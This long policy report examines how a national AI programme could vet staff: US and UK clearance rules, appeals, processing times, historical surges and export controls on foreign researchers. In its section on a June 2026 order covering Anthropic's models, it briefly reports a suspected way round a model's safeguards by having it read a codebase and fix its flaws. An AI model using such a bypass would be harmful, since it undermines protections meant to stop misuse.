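Adjudicators look at how recently and how often an applicant used cannabis, whether they intend to use it again and whether they generally obey federal law, according to ClearanceJobs (2026). In December 2021 Avril Haines, then director of national intelligence, advised agencies that past recreational use was relevant but should not decide a case by itself. She also suggested telling applicants to stop using cannabis by the time they signed the questionnaire. Direct investments in cannabis businesses could also count against them.

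The engineer stopped before filling in the form, which helps. He should also sign a statement promising not to use drugs again and accepting that he would lose his clearance if he did. Six weeks is a short break after regular use, so an adjudicator deciding the case today might well refuse him. His chances should be good if he stays off cannabis for a year, but they will be much worse if he uses it again after signing the form, because the Appeal Board has treated drug use by people who knew the rules as evidence of poor judgement.

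Lying about an issue on the form would be riskier than admitting it. A deliberate false answer is a federal crime and a separate ground for refusing a clearance under Guideline E, and the applicant's friends may tell the investigator the truth.

A partial change in federal cannabis law has not helped clearance applicants so far. In April 2026 the Justice Department (2026) moved some medical cannabis products from Schedule I, the most restricted group of drugs, to Schedule III. *Any Re-Leaf for Security Clearance Holders and Applicants* (Arnold & Porter, 2026) advises that cannabis use remains disqualifying, because SEAD 4 covers controlled substances in all five schedules.

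This reasoning may not settle every case, since people with prescriptions can lawfully take other Schedule III drugs, such as some codeine painkillers. A cannabis patient with a state licence might argue that the same principle now applies to them. Applicants would take a large risk by relying on that argument before the director of national intelligence had endorsed it.

The rules on cannabis could still change. *DEA Says Trump's Marijuana Rescheduling Move Isn't Weakened By Federal Watchdog Report* (Angell, 2026) reported that a hearing on moving cannabis more widely to Schedule III was continuing in late October. In September, a Democrat and a Republican in Congress introduced a bill to stop agencies from refusing clearances over past cannabis use, according to *People Couldn't Be Denied Federal Jobs Or Security Clearances* (Angell, 2026). The bill would help people like the engineer,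 who can already improve his case by waiting, but the researcher from Hangzhou has no comparable remedy because she can't change where her parents live.

### Refusal rates and appeals

The government has not published a current refusal rate that covers all agencies. According to reports to Congress in the mid-2010s, most intelligence agencies refused clearance in fewer than 10% of decisions. Such figures understate the number of people kept out by vetting, because some applicants withdraw when a problem emerges or lose their sponsor, and other people never apply.

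Money problems have long been the most common issue in contractors' published cases. Personal conduct, drugs, criminal conduct and foreign influence also appear often. AI researchers would probably have fewer unpaid debts and more relatives abroad.

An applicant who disagrees with a refusal can appeal, but the procedure depends on the employer. For a contractor's employee, the Department of Defense's *Defense Industrial Personnel Security Clearance Review Program* (1992) provides for something close to a trial:

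1. The government sends a statement of reasons, which lists the facts and guidelines behind its concerns. The applicant has 20 days to reply.
2. The applicant can ask for a hearing before an administrative judge, or for a decision on the papers alone. At a hearing, the government has to prove any facts the applicant disputes. The applicant can bring a lawyer, call witnesses and question the government's witnesses, but has to persuade the judge that clearance is safe.
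3. The losing side has 15 days to give notice of an appeal to the Appeal Board. The Board looks for errors in the judge's decision and doesn't accept new evidence.

After a final denial, an applicant must usually wait a year before applying again. The engineer who had used cannabis could use that year to complete the period of abstinence he lacked.

Civilian employees of the Department of Defense also receive written reasons and can reply. They can then appeal to a board in their part of the department, in writing or by appearing before an administrative judge. The judge only makes a recommendation, so an employee has weaker procedural protection than a contractor in the same laboratory. This is another small advantage of keeping researchers on a company's payroll.

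Neither group can expect much help from the courts. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that nobody has a right to a clearance and that a federal employment board could not review the merits of a refusal. Courts have since been very reluctant to question adjudicators' decisions, though they sometimes hear claims that an agency broke its own procedures or violated the Constitution.

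### Q clearances, compartmented intelligence and Developed Vetting

A programme that used the national laboratories, worked with intelligence agencies or shared secrets with Britain would meet other systems too.

| | Q clearance | Compartmented intelligence | Developed Vetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used for | Nuclear weapons information | Intelligence sources and methods | Regular access to British Top Secret material |
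| Who decides | Department of Energy | Intelligence agency, or DCSA for most defence staff | UK Security Vetting or the sponsoring department |
| Citizenship or residence | US citizen | US citizen, with rare exceptions | Usually ten years' residence in Britain, nationality rules vary by job |
| Appeal | Hearing before an administrative judge | Usually within the agency | Internal appeal, then an independent panel for existing staff and contractors |

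A Q clearance depends on the same thirteen guidelines as a Top Secret clearance. The Department of Energy also tests applicants for illegal drugs. The Bond Amendment further restricts access to Restricted Data, compartmented intelligence and certain special programmes for people who have served at least a year in prison for a crime, left the armed forces dishonourably or been found mentally incompetent. An agency can waive these restrictions in deserving cases.

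Federal and contractor employees at the department's laboratories have the same right to a hearing. Revised rules from the Department of Energy (2024) also let both groups appeal if they believe officials took away their clearance in retaliation for whistleblowing. An AI programme would need similar protection if it expected cleared researchers to report safety problems that embarrassed their managers.

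Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI) is intelligence that agencies divide into closed groups, or compartments, to protect how they obtained it. It is not a clearance level above Top Secret. A person needs both SCI eligibility and approval for each compartment. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Scattered Castles* (2008), Intelligence Community Directive 704 and its supporting rules set common standards for vetting and appeals in 2008. They also named a shared database, Scattered Castles, where agencies can check whether another agency has already approved someone. A visiting researcher might therefore not need a second investigation, but would still need approval for each compartment.

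Developed Vetting is Britain's main form of vetting for people who regularly handle Top Secret material without supervision. UK Security Vetting, part of the Cabinet Office, does most of the work. It checks criminal and credit records, examines the applicant's finances in detail, contacts referees and asks MI5, the domestic intelligence service, for any relevant information. A vetting officer then interviews the applicant at length and can ask about family, relationships, health, drinking, drugs, money and political views.

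The British and American systems cover much the same risks, but Britain relies more on the interview and its published criteria are less detailed. British applicants therefore have less guidance for predicting a decision or arguing that a problem is no longer serious. British law has no equivalent of the Bond Amendment's absolute ban on granting clearances to current drug users, though recent use can lead to refusal.

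In Britain, existing government staff and contractors who have exhausted internal appeals can go to the Security Vetting Appeals Panel, which advises the head of the department, but people applying for their first government job can't. An AI researcher whom the British government rejected during recruitment would have less chance to challenge the decision than someone joining an American defence contractor.

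## How fast and how many people can be cleared

Most applicants who finish the process get their clearance. The director of the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals said that 98% of applications and reinvestigations received favourable decisions, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026). AI researchers would probably be approved less often because so many have relatives abroad, but for most of them the wait would still be a bigger problem than the risk of refusal.

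CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, had about 250 prospective hires waiting for clearances in September 2026, while it was trying to rebuild after staff cuts the year before (DiMolfetta 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). A national AI programme could have several thousand people waiting at once.

### The latest waiting times

The most recent detailed figures cover April to June 2026, the third quarter of the government's fiscal year. They give several waiting times rather than one, because officials time different parts of the process for different groups of people. Jones counts five such measures in *DCSA Processing Times*.

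| What officials time | Whose cases | Average | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation only | High-risk cases, fastest 90% | 67 days | April–June 2026 |
| Investigation only | High-risk cases, all | 82 days | April–June 2026 |
| First request for information to final decision | High-risk cases across government, fastest 90% | 148 days | January–March 2026 |
| Start of case to final decision | Top Secret for defence contractors' staff, all cases | 243 days | Reported September 2026 |
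| Preliminary decision to let someone start work | High-risk cases, agencies that report it | 24 days | April–June 2026 |
| Whole vetting process | Applicants to intelligence agencies | 9–12 months | Undated |

The "high-risk" tier includes Top Secret clearances. The contractor figure comes from ClearanceJobs, and the figure for intelligence agencies comes from the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Intelligence Community security clearance process*. The rest are from the Performance Accountability Council.

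Investigations have become much faster. Investigating the fastest 90% of high-risk cases took an average of 157 days in July to September 2025, more than twice the latest figure. But an investigation is only the middle of the process, so a researcher waiting to open classified files needs to know the end-to-end time. For high-risk cases, the latest end-to-end result is about twice the Council's target of 75 days.

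Contractors' staff wait longer than anyone else in the table except applicants to intelligence agencies. Their wait is 243 days, with 20 to start the case, 97 for the investigation and 126 for adjudication. A Secret clearance is not much quicker for them, at 197 days, because adjudication alone takes 117 days.

### Why the figures disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from leaving out slow cases. In 2004 Congress told agencies to measure the fastest 90%, and officials have only recently begun to switch to measuring all cases. For high-risk investigations, the latest average is 67 days for the fastest 90% and 82 days for all cases, so the slowest tenth must average about 217 days.

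The 148-day average across government covers only the fastest 90% of cases, while the 243-day average for contractors covers all of them, but this difference can't explain the whole gap. If contractors' fastest 90% also averaged 148 days, the slowest tenth would have to average about three years to bring the overall average to 243 days. Contractors' staff therefore probably wait longer than most other applicants. This is a disadvantage of hiring researchers through companies, although higher pay and the chance to keep their shares may make up for it.

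The Performance Accountability Council's own documents also conflict. Its main report for April to June gives 67 days for high-risk investigations and about 121,000 pending cases at DCSA. Its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026), for the same quarter, gives 60 days and more than 152,000 pending cases, up from a low of 98,000 in January.

The 60-day figure may be out of date, because the Performance Accountability Council used the same wording, "from 157 to 60 days", in its supplement for the previous quarter. The two counts of pending cases may differ because the larger one seems to include about 27,000 follow-up investigations triggered by automated alerts about people who already had clearances. Without them it would be about 125,000, close to the figure in the main report. Neither document explains the difference.

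Officials sometimes revise old figures without saying so. Jones noticed that the government-wide time for a Secret clearance in late 2025 was 104 days in one quarterly report and 92 in the next. The figure for Top Secret investigations changed more. In its report for January to March 2026, the Performance Accountability Council gave an average of 57 days "by the end of the quarter", but three months later it gave 90 days for the same quarter. The 57-day average probably covers only the last few weeks of the quarter.

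A more serious problem is that many older figures are inaccurate. In *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), the US Government Accountability Office recalculated 42 timeliness statistics from seven agencies and found that 36 of them (86%) were inaccurate. A third of the 42 were wrong by at least 20%.

Most of the errors had the same cause. DCSA was supposed to remove the 10% of cases that took longest from start to finish and calculate every average from the rest. But it also removed the slowest 10% separately for each phase, so a case with a very long investigation could be left out of the investigation average and still count towards the adjudication average. This made every phase look faster than it was. One agency's average for starting a case came out at 28 days instead of 36, and the Department of Defense appeared to have met a target for contractors that it had missed.

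The mistake affected figures from 2020 to 2024 and about 95% of clearances across government. DCSA corrected its method from October 2024, so the 2026 figures should be free of this error. If anything, the recent improvement is larger than a comparison with the old figures suggests.

GAO also found that reported clearance times left out the 3 to 10 days that people usually take to fill in the questionnaire, and another 2 to 5 days if they have to correct it. Officials planned to start counting this time in fiscal 2026. Until they do so consistently, a programme should add up to about two weeks to any published average.

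### How 5,000 applicants would affect the queue

A simple formula from queueing theory gives a rough check on these numbers:

average wait = pending cases ÷ cases completed per day

In the year to March 2026, DCSA's volume was about 142,000 initial high-risk cases and 399,000 moderate-risk ones, the tier that includes Secret clearances. Together that is about 1,480 a day. With 121,000 cases pending, the expected wait for an investigation is:

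121,000 ÷ 1,480 = 82 days

With 152,000 cases pending, the formula gives a wait of 103 days. The cases DCSA completed between April and June took an average of about 64 days across both tiers. A longer estimate makes sense because the queue was growing, so new cases would have more work ahead of them than the completed cases had.

Suppose a national AI programme submitted 5,000 Top Secret applications on the same day. That is roughly its whole permanent staff at the upper end of the earlier estimate, including researchers, administrators and data-centre technicians. If investigators could work on any case, the applications would add a little over three days to the queue (5,000 ÷ 1,480 cases a day). If the applications competed only with other high-risk cases, of which DCSA completes about 390 a day, they would add about 13 days.

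Even 13 days is short compared with the 243 days that contractors' staff already wait. Half of the 5,000 could probably start secret work after about eight months, or perhaps slightly sooner, because a few very slow cases pull the average above the typical wait.

Priority handling could shorten the wait. Jones's *What DCSA Actually Does* reports that adjudication took only 40 days on average for high-risk cases across government that closed between July and September 2025. If officials put the programme's files first and reached that speed, the total would fall from 243 days to 157. Other applicants would wait up to 13 days longer if the programme's 5,000 applicants overtook them. Agencies might accept that once, but they would probably object if the programme got priority every year.

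Letting people start on partial checks would make the most difference. Suppose the early decision takes 24 days, the current average for high-risk cases.

| Arrangement | When half of the 5,000 could start |
|---|---|
| Full clearance, normal queue | About 8 months |
| Full clearance, adjudication in 40 days | About 5 months |
| Early start, 60% of applicants qualify | 4–6 weeks |
| Early start, 40% of applicants qualify | Probably more than 6 months |

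The last two rows are far apart because the halfway mark of 2,500 people falls between their numbers of early starters. If 3,000 people qualify for an early start, the programme reaches 2,500 within weeks. If only 2,000 qualify, it has to wait for another 500 from the applicants whose records were too complicated for an early decision. Family ties abroad could therefore greatly affect how quickly the programme gets going, even if nearly everyone eventually receives a clearance.

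### What would hold a programme back

The total number of cases is unlikely to be the main limit. DCSA's pending cases fell from 215,000 to 101,000 in the year to March 2026. The number then grew by 20,000 in three months because of ordinary changes in demand, such as military recruitment and seasonal hiring. Another 5,000 applications would be well within that variation.

Automated monitoring has created new work for investigators. Cleared people used to go through a full reinvestigation every few years, but DCSA stopped taking most requests for these at the end of June 2026 and now relies on continuous record checks. When a check finds something, an investigator may have to follow it up. Pending follow-ups rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter.

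Difficult cases would slow an AI programme more than they slow the average agency. Investigators may need to trace years of foreign travel or find someone who can confirm a job at a university abroad. If 40% of the programme's applicants took as long as the slowest tenth do now, and the rest took 67 days, investigations would average 127 days instead of 82. The 40% is an assumption, but a plausible one for a group that includes many naturalised citizens.

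Adjudication now limits clearances more than investigation does, at least for contractors. ClearanceJobs' *How long does it take to process a security clearance* (2025) records that investigation took longer than adjudication for contractors' Top Secret cases up to early 2025. DCSA then completed investigations so quickly that cases built up awaiting adjudication. In March 2026, its adjudication backlog was 3,000 Top Secret-level cases and 9,000 Secret-level cases, according to the Information Security Oversight Office.

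According to The Cipher Brief's *A background check logjam is a national security problem*, DCSA made about 668,000 adjudicative decisions in a year around 2023, so 5,000 more would add less than 1%. But most of those decisions are quick, while many of the programme's cases would involve foreign ties that someone has to weigh carefully. A backlog of 3,000 Top Secret cases was enough to worry officials, and a programme could submit more than that in a few weeks. Agreeing a schedule with DCSA and submitting a few hundred applications a month would avoid much of this problem.

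Secure rooms could delay a new site for longer than vetting does. People who handle Top Secret material usually need a room that officials have accredited, with controls on entry, phones and electronic signals. Industry representatives told the advisory committee in March that accreditation was taking 12 to 18 months. If a programme applied for clearances and began work on its building on the same day, thousands of researchers could be cleared before they had a room where they could read Top Secret material.

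Assuming 10 square metres each, 2,000 researchers would need 20,000 square metres of such space, plus room for computers. The computers also need approval. In early 2026, DCSA took an average of 64 days to authorise a contractor's classified system, but a cluster of many thousands of AI chips would be far larger and more complicated than most of those systems.

Existing space would help, and the programme could begin at a national laboratory or lease rooms that another contractor no longer needs. Since January 2026, contractors have been able to approve some storage areas themselves under DCSA's procedures. Congress has also set up a pilot scheme in which small companies and universities share a provider's classified systems. Both changes could help smaller teams, though neither is aimed at housing several thousand AI researchers.

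Some jobs also require access to compartmented intelligence, for which contractor staff must go through a further nomination and briefing. An Air Force pilot programme cut the time this takes by 60% to 80%, and officials valued the working time saved at about $100 million a year. As of March, other parts of the military had not adopted it.

### Earlier surges

Governments have dealt with sudden demand for vetting before, usually by letting people start early or by checking some of them less thoroughly.

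The Manhattan Project could not wait for full investigations. The army took over university research groups whose members already knew much of the secret work, so keeping them from working until it had checked them would have stopped the project without protecting what they knew. The army also let many recruits start before their checks were complete. General Groves relied heavily on compartmentation, which limited how much any one person could learn.

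J. Robert Oppenheimer was the best-known case. Army security officers were still objecting to his past links with communists months after he began running Los Alamos. In July 1943 Groves ordered them to clear him without delay, whatever information they had, because he was "absolutely essential to the project". The decision was good for the bomb project, but it left the doubts about him unresolved. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission revoked his clearance, largely because of associations the army had known about in 1943. The Department of Energy annulled that decision in 2022, on the grounds that the process had been unfair. The army also cleared some people during the war who were spies.

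The next surge came when the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 required the FBI to investigate the character, associations and loyalty of everyone who would have access to Restricted Data. The new Commission had inherited a large workforce that the army had vetted to a different standard. Congress let those people keep their access while the FBI investigated them, which kept the laboratories open but meant that some staff handled secrets for a long time with only the army's checks.

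The FBI's workload grew again in 1947, when President Truman ordered loyalty checks on all federal employees and the bureau had to search its files for more than two million names. Congress reduced the load in 1952 by moving most of the atomic investigations to the Civil Service Commission. The FBI kept the investigations for the most sensitive jobs and any case in which the first check raised a question of loyalty. Sorting cases by risk was probably the least harmful of the historical remedies, because the most experienced investigators still checked the people who could do the most damage.

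The backlog of 2018 was much larger, and grew out of an earlier attempt to work faster. The government's biggest investigation contractor, USIS, was under pressure to meet monthly targets, and the Justice Department accused it of submitting at least 665,000 investigations between 2008 and 2012 without a proper quality review. The government dropped the company in 2014 after hackers broke into its systems, and suddenly lost much of its capacity to investigate. Pending cases rose to about 725,000 by the spring of 2018, nearly five times the higher figure for mid-2026.

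Cutting this backlog was the first task of the Trusted Workforce reform, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Transition Report* (2025). Officials brought in more investigators, allowed more interviews by phone and video, and postponed many routine reinvestigations. ExecutiveGov reported that the average time for a Top Secret clearance fell from 305 days in 2019 to 135 in the third quarter of 2020. The Department of Defense also increased the number of people under automated monitoring from 1.4 million to 2.2 million in less than a year.

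Some of that gain came from investigating less. Automated checks can find an arrest or a large debt sooner than a reinvestigation every five years, but they don't include interviews with neighbours. The 2020 figures also contain the calculation error that GAO later found, so the true times were probably somewhat longer.

Waits for new Top Secret clearances grew again from 2022 to 2025, partly because the computer system meant to support the reform was years late. DCSA paused work on the system in 2024 after missing several deadlines, and now hopes to complete it in fiscal 2027, eight years after the original date.

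### Delays in Britain

Britain had its own backlog after the pandemic. In January 2023 the National Audit Office, which audits central government, reported that UK Security Vetting had been missing its targets since 2021, including one to complete 85% of Developed Vetting cases within 95 days. Demand had risen, the organisation was short of staff and its computer system was old. Managers gave priority to new applicants and postponed renewals, much as American officials had done a few years earlier. Performance later recovered.

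The British target is the share of cases finished by a deadline, so it can't be compared directly with an American average time. A deadline tells most applicants more about what to expect than an average does, but it gives managers little reason to hurry a case that has already missed it.

British departments have another way to use people who are waiting for Developed Vetting. Someone with Security Check clearance, the level below, may see Top Secret material occasionally and under supervision, so a researcher could attend particular meetings or read particular files long before the full process ends. This works best when only a few people need it, because each takes up a supervisor's time.

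### Interim clearances

An American applicant can start early in two ways, which official statistics do not always separate. A preliminary determination lets someone begin a job after officials have reviewed the questionnaire, fingerprints and the most useful records. It does not necessarily allow access to classified information, for which the person needs an interim clearance.

The Performance Accountability Council estimates that about 80% of people in federal vetting can start work before the final decision. This estimate is a weak guide for an AI programme because it draws on data from only about half of agencies and includes many low-risk jobs, such as temporary posts at the Department of Agriculture. DCSA doesn't publish how long contractors wait for interim clearances.

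An interim Top Secret clearance gives a contractor's employee access to most Top Secret information, but to nuclear Restricted Data only at the lower classification levels. Officials normally grant one only if the first checks show nothing that needs explaining. They can withdraw it at any time, and an applicant who is refused one can't appeal. A researcher whose parents live in Hangzhou would almost certainly have to wait for the final decision, while a colleague with no foreign ties and a clean record might start within weeks.

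Interim clearances are risky because people who are later refused clearance keep what they have learned. If 3,000 people started on interim clearances and the government later refused 2% of them, in line with the overall rate, 60 people would have spent months with secrets they were not fit to hold. Most would probably have undeclared debts or drug use rather than be foreign agents, but a foreign intelligence service would take care to send someone whose records looked clean.

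A programme could reduce this risk by giving new researchers access to more sensitive work as their vetting progresses. They could begin with published methods and older models, move to current experiments on an interim clearance, and learn the most valuable methods only after the final decision. A team leader would have to keep track of what each person was allowed to hear, which is harder if the whole group shares an office and a chat channel.

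### Accepting existing clearances

People who already have a clearance are the quickest to clear. In 2019 the Department of Defense took about 40 days to accept a clearance that another organisation had granted. By early 2026 it took one day, though this rose to two the next quarter.

That applies to moves within the department. The intelligence agencies warn applicants that an existing clearance may not speed up the nine to twelve months of vetting, because some agencies want their own polygraph or medical examination. GAO found in 2024 that data for the government as a whole were too poor to show how often agencies accepted each other's decisions.

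At the committee's meeting on 2 September 2026, LaToya Coleman of the defence contractor Mantech said that unresolved alerts from continuous vetting had also prevented cleared employees from moving to new jobs or programmes (ExecutiveGov). Companies had no dependable estimate of how long DCSA would take to resolve the alerts. About 984,000 contractor employees are under this monitoring, so even a small proportion of slow alerts could affect many people.

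Few frontier AI researchers have clearances to transfer, but the programme could fill many of its other jobs with people who do, including security officers, data-centre technicians and engineers from the national laboratories. If 1,500 of the 5,000 applicants already had suitable clearances, they could start almost at once, leaving DCSA with 3,500 new cases. They could set up the secure site while the researchers wait for clearance.

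### More staff and the use of AI

Hiring more investigators made sense in 2018, when investigations were the main bottleneck. In 2026 it would help contractors' staff much less, because the extra files would wait for adjudication. More adjudicators would be a better investment, but they need training and, for the hardest cases, experience. A programme that expects thousands of applicants should fund the extra adjudicators at least several months before it starts recruiting.

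Automation can free some of adjudicators' time. DCSA's eVetting service already approves simple cases, and the Council estimates that it lets people in moderate-risk public trust jobs start work more than 20 days sooner. AI researchers with foreign relatives would benefit indirectly if adjudicators had fewer simple cases to review.

A DCSA official told DiMolfetta in June that AI could cut parts of the vetting process from months to hours. In its strategic plan from the same month, DCSA (2026) aims to have at least ten AI projects in regular use by March 2027. It also wants to make video interviews standard, and promises that a person will still make every decision about trust.

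These uses are plausible. Software can spot a missing address before DCSA has to return the form, match a name across several databases or summarise a long credit history. But the official's claim is only about individual tasks, and DCSA has not published how much time its tools save on a whole case or how often they miss something important. An error in a widely used tool could affect thousands of files before anyone noticed, compared with a few for the same error by one investigator.

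AI also can't remove waits that depend on other people. A former landlord may not answer for weeks, and a foreign university may not reply at all. Even if DCSA could cut contractors' Top Secret investigations from 97 days to zero, applicants would still wait 146 days for the rest of the process. A tool that halved the time adjudicators spend on difficult files could save up to 63 days, which is more than halving the investigation time would save.

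## Foreign researchers who cannot hold a clearance

Faster vetting doesn't help a researcher who isn't a US citizen. The available figures roughly suggest that citizens make up only 30% to 60% of the leading AI researchers in the United States. If so, a national programme would have to find another way to use the rest or do without them.

### Why a clearance requires citizenship

Executive Order 12968, which President Clinton signed in 1995, allows only US citizens to hold a clearance. The rule is partly about loyalty, because a foreign national still has legal duties to another government. It also exists because American investigators can't easily interview neighbours or check police records in another country, especially a hostile one.

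The main exception is a Limited Access Authorization. An agency can grant one to a non-citizen with rare expertise if a particular project urgently needs that person and no suitable citizen is readily available. It covers only that project's classified information, up to the Secret level, and excludes nuclear Restricted Data, intelligence and anything the United States would not release to the person's own country. Investigators must also be able to check the past ten years of the person's life. The government treats these authorisations as rare and publishes no regular count of them.

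Such an authorisation would be useless for Top Secret AI research. It might suit a few Canadian or British specialists doing Secret work. A Chinese citizen would have almost no chance of getting one, because the programme would exist largely to keep its secrets from China.

Allied governments can also vouch for their own people. Under its security agreements, the United States can share secrets with officials and contractors whom an ally has cleared for a joint project, much as it admitted the British Mission to Los Alamos. If Britain were a partner in an AI programme, a British government researcher with Developed Vetting could join this way. The arrangement would not normally cover a British engineer at OpenAI, who doesn't represent Britain and usually has no such vetting.

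### Faster naturalisation

The other way to get around the citizenship rule is to make the researcher a citizen. Permanent residents usually wait five years for citizenship, or three if they are married to a citizen. The Immigration and Nationality Act lets senior officials waive most of that wait for someone who has made an extraordinary contribution to national security and has lived in the country for at least a year. But it allows only five such naturalisations a year, so a programme that wanted 300 foreign researchers would need 60 years to naturalise them all this way.

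Another law lets the CIA obtain permanent residence for up to 100 people a year, including family members, but they would still have to wait for citizenship. Military service can be a faster route to citizenship. Between 2009 and 2016, the armed forces recruited more than 10,000 immigrants with medical or language skills and offered them early citizenship. However, AI researchers might be as reluctant to join the military as physicists were in 1943.

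Congress could raise the limit of five, a small reform for a national programme, but this would only make researchers eligible to apply for a clearance. Someone who became a citizen after one year would have weaker ties to the United States than the researcher from Hangzhou, who had been a citizen for four years and still seemed more likely than not to be refused.

### Unclassified work beside classified work

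Most foreign researchers would have to work on the unclassified side of the programme. For example, they might develop training methods on older models while a cleared team applied the best results to a classified model. National laboratories already combine open research with closed areas.

The cleared team could read everything its foreign colleagues wrote, but couldn't tell them which ideas had failed on the secret model or why. The open group would waste time on ideas the cleared team already knew had failed, and its members would probably guess some secrets from the questions they received.

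### Deemed exports

Export controls can apply to unclassified work. Under the Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. Explaining a process aloud or letting someone read it on a screen can count as a release. An engineer who would need a licence to send a design to Beijing also needs one to show it to a Chinese colleague in San Francisco.

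Export law does not count permanent residents, refugees or people with asylum as foreign persons. A Canadian with permanent residence could therefore work with controlled technology, although she could not read a classified file. The rules also exempt published information and most basic research that scientists intend to publish, but a secret AI programme would benefit little from that exemption.

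The same rules can affect whom a company hires. An employer that sponsors a foreign engineer for one of the main skilled-work visas must certify whether the job will require an export licence. If so, the employer must keep the engineer away from the controlled technology until the licence is granted.

### How a technology control plan works

Defence contractors, chipmakers and universities manage these risks with technology control plans, which are written procedures for deciding who may use controlled technology and on what terms. According to Just Security, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security looks for six elements: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. At an AI company, a plan could work like this:

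1. The company identifies its sensitive assets and the jobs that require them.
2. It establishes whether each employee is a foreign person and checks names against government lists of restricted people and organisations. For most jobs this is enough.
3. It looks more closely at foreign staff who use unreleased models or test them for knowledge of weapons or hacking. This review covers "substantive contacts" with countries of concern, such as regular travel, continuing contact with their officials or citizens, and business or financial ties.
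4. It checks the few people who can copy the weights or disable a model's safeguards most thoroughly, with a detailed questionnaire, continuous vetting and criteria adapted from the government's thirteen guidelines.
5. It restricts each person's access to match these decisions, and records how people use the models.
6. It applies for an individual licence when a foreign employee still needs controlled technology.

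The substantive-contacts test comes from section 126.18 of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the State Department's rules on military technology. Under that section, an employee's nationality alone does not bar access, but contacts that suggest a risk of diversion can.

Recording access to controlled information is harder at an AI company than at a missile factory. A factory can log who opened which drawing, but an internal AI model can produce controlled information on request without the employee opening a file. Just Security therefore recommends logging employees' prompts and the model's outputs. These logs would also be valuable to a spy, so the company would have to protect them as carefully as the model.

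Each licence application covers one person and includes a résumé, which officials use to assess the risk that the technology will end up somewhere it shouldn't. They can approve the application on condition that the company follows its control plan. This is manageable for a few dozen people, but a company with 600 foreign researchers in controlled jobs would need 600 applications, and all of those researchers would have to do other work while they waited.

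### Why Chinese nationals face the hardest rules

Some exceptions in the export rules let companies share certain technologies with citizens of partner countries without a licence. Just Security notes that no comparable exception covers Chinese citizens, so their employers have to apply for a licence. The State Department's policy is to refuse such applications for military technology. A company can't always predict whether a model's answer will count as civilian or military technology, so it may have to keep Chinese nationals out of some weapons-related tests.

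Foreign researchers who face the strictest controls under the deemed-export rule tend to remain subject to them longest, because they wait a long time for the permanent residence that would exempt them.

The political case for treating Chinese citizens differently rests largely on China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, which requires citizens to assist the state's intelligence work. Senators Tom Cotton and Mike Lee argued in a letter to the energy secretary that this duty applies to every Chinese citizen, wherever they live (Office of Senator Lee, 2026). For a researcher in California, the legal duty matters less than China's ability to enforce it, and Chinese officials can threaten the researcher's parents with or without the law.

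### The Anthropic case of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an export-control order covering its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, could use them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirmed that this included its own foreign employees.

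The company could not tell which of its users were foreign, so to follow the nationality rule it disabled both models overnight for every customer, including Americans. Its older models remained available.

Accounts of the reason for the export controls differ. Kim (2026), in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*, relays a Reuters report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick expressed concern in his letter about military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia exploiting the models. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details. It believed the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards by asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company said the demonstration it reviewed had found only minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

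Neither account suggests that a foreign employee had done anything wrong. Anthropic's staff lost access because of a concern about outsiders.

It was also unclear which employees the order covered. Permanent residents would normally be exempt under export law, but Anthropic described the order as applying to "any foreign national", and Fortune (2026) reported that it covered the company's non-citizen employees. A manager who had to comply that Friday evening would have had good reason to cut off everyone without a US passport and check later who was exempt.

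The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after two weeks of negotiation, and Anthropic began restoring access. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes a post in which Lutnick cited a new evaluation of the risks and confirmed that deemed exports no longer needed a licence. The decision applied only to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, so the government could issue a similar order for another model or company.

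Anthropic has not published the number of employees who lost access or an estimate of the work it lost. If it had 1,800 researchers and engineers and a third of them were foreign persons, about 600 people would have been unable to use the company's best models for 18 days. They could still have written code with older models, but they could not have studied the new ones, measured their behaviour or tested improvements to them. A foreign safety researcher could not have checked a fix for the weakness that apparently prompted the order.

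Sudden exclusion is especially damaging because researchers have no time to hand over their work. Experiments lose the people who understand them, and the remaining staff must either pause the work or do it badly. A control plan that moves someone off a project over a month gives a colleague time to learn the code.

The June order may affect recruitment in the longer term. Just Security cites reporting by The Information that officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees from frontier models, and that the order revived fears of a wider crackdown. A researcher choosing between San Francisco and London would reasonably take that into account. There is no public evidence that anyone left Anthropic because of the order, but 18 days is too short to show much.

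Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls based on users' nationality. A national programme would need to go further by identifying in advance which jobs would stop if its foreign staff lost access. It should have a citizen who can take over each of those jobs, even if that person is less skilled.

### Foreign scientists at the national laboratories

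The Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories have employed foreign scientists close to secret work for decades. *Testimony of Mr. Jeremy Ison* (Ison, 2026), given to a House committee in July, describes how the department now screens them. Officials check government records on every foreign national who asks for access, whether as a visitor or an employee. Those from countries the department considers sensitive also go through counterintelligence vetting. An updated order, 142.3C, has added a questionnaire to make the vetting more rigorous.

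The department also assesses the research itself, using a Science and Technology Risk Matrix that it introduced in 2019 and updated in 2026. The matrix sorts unclassified technologies, including AI and quantum computing, by risk, and managers use it to decide which foreign engagements need extra controls. Counterintelligence officers at the laboratories advise on individual cases. Physical barriers and separate computer systems isolate the most sensitive projects.

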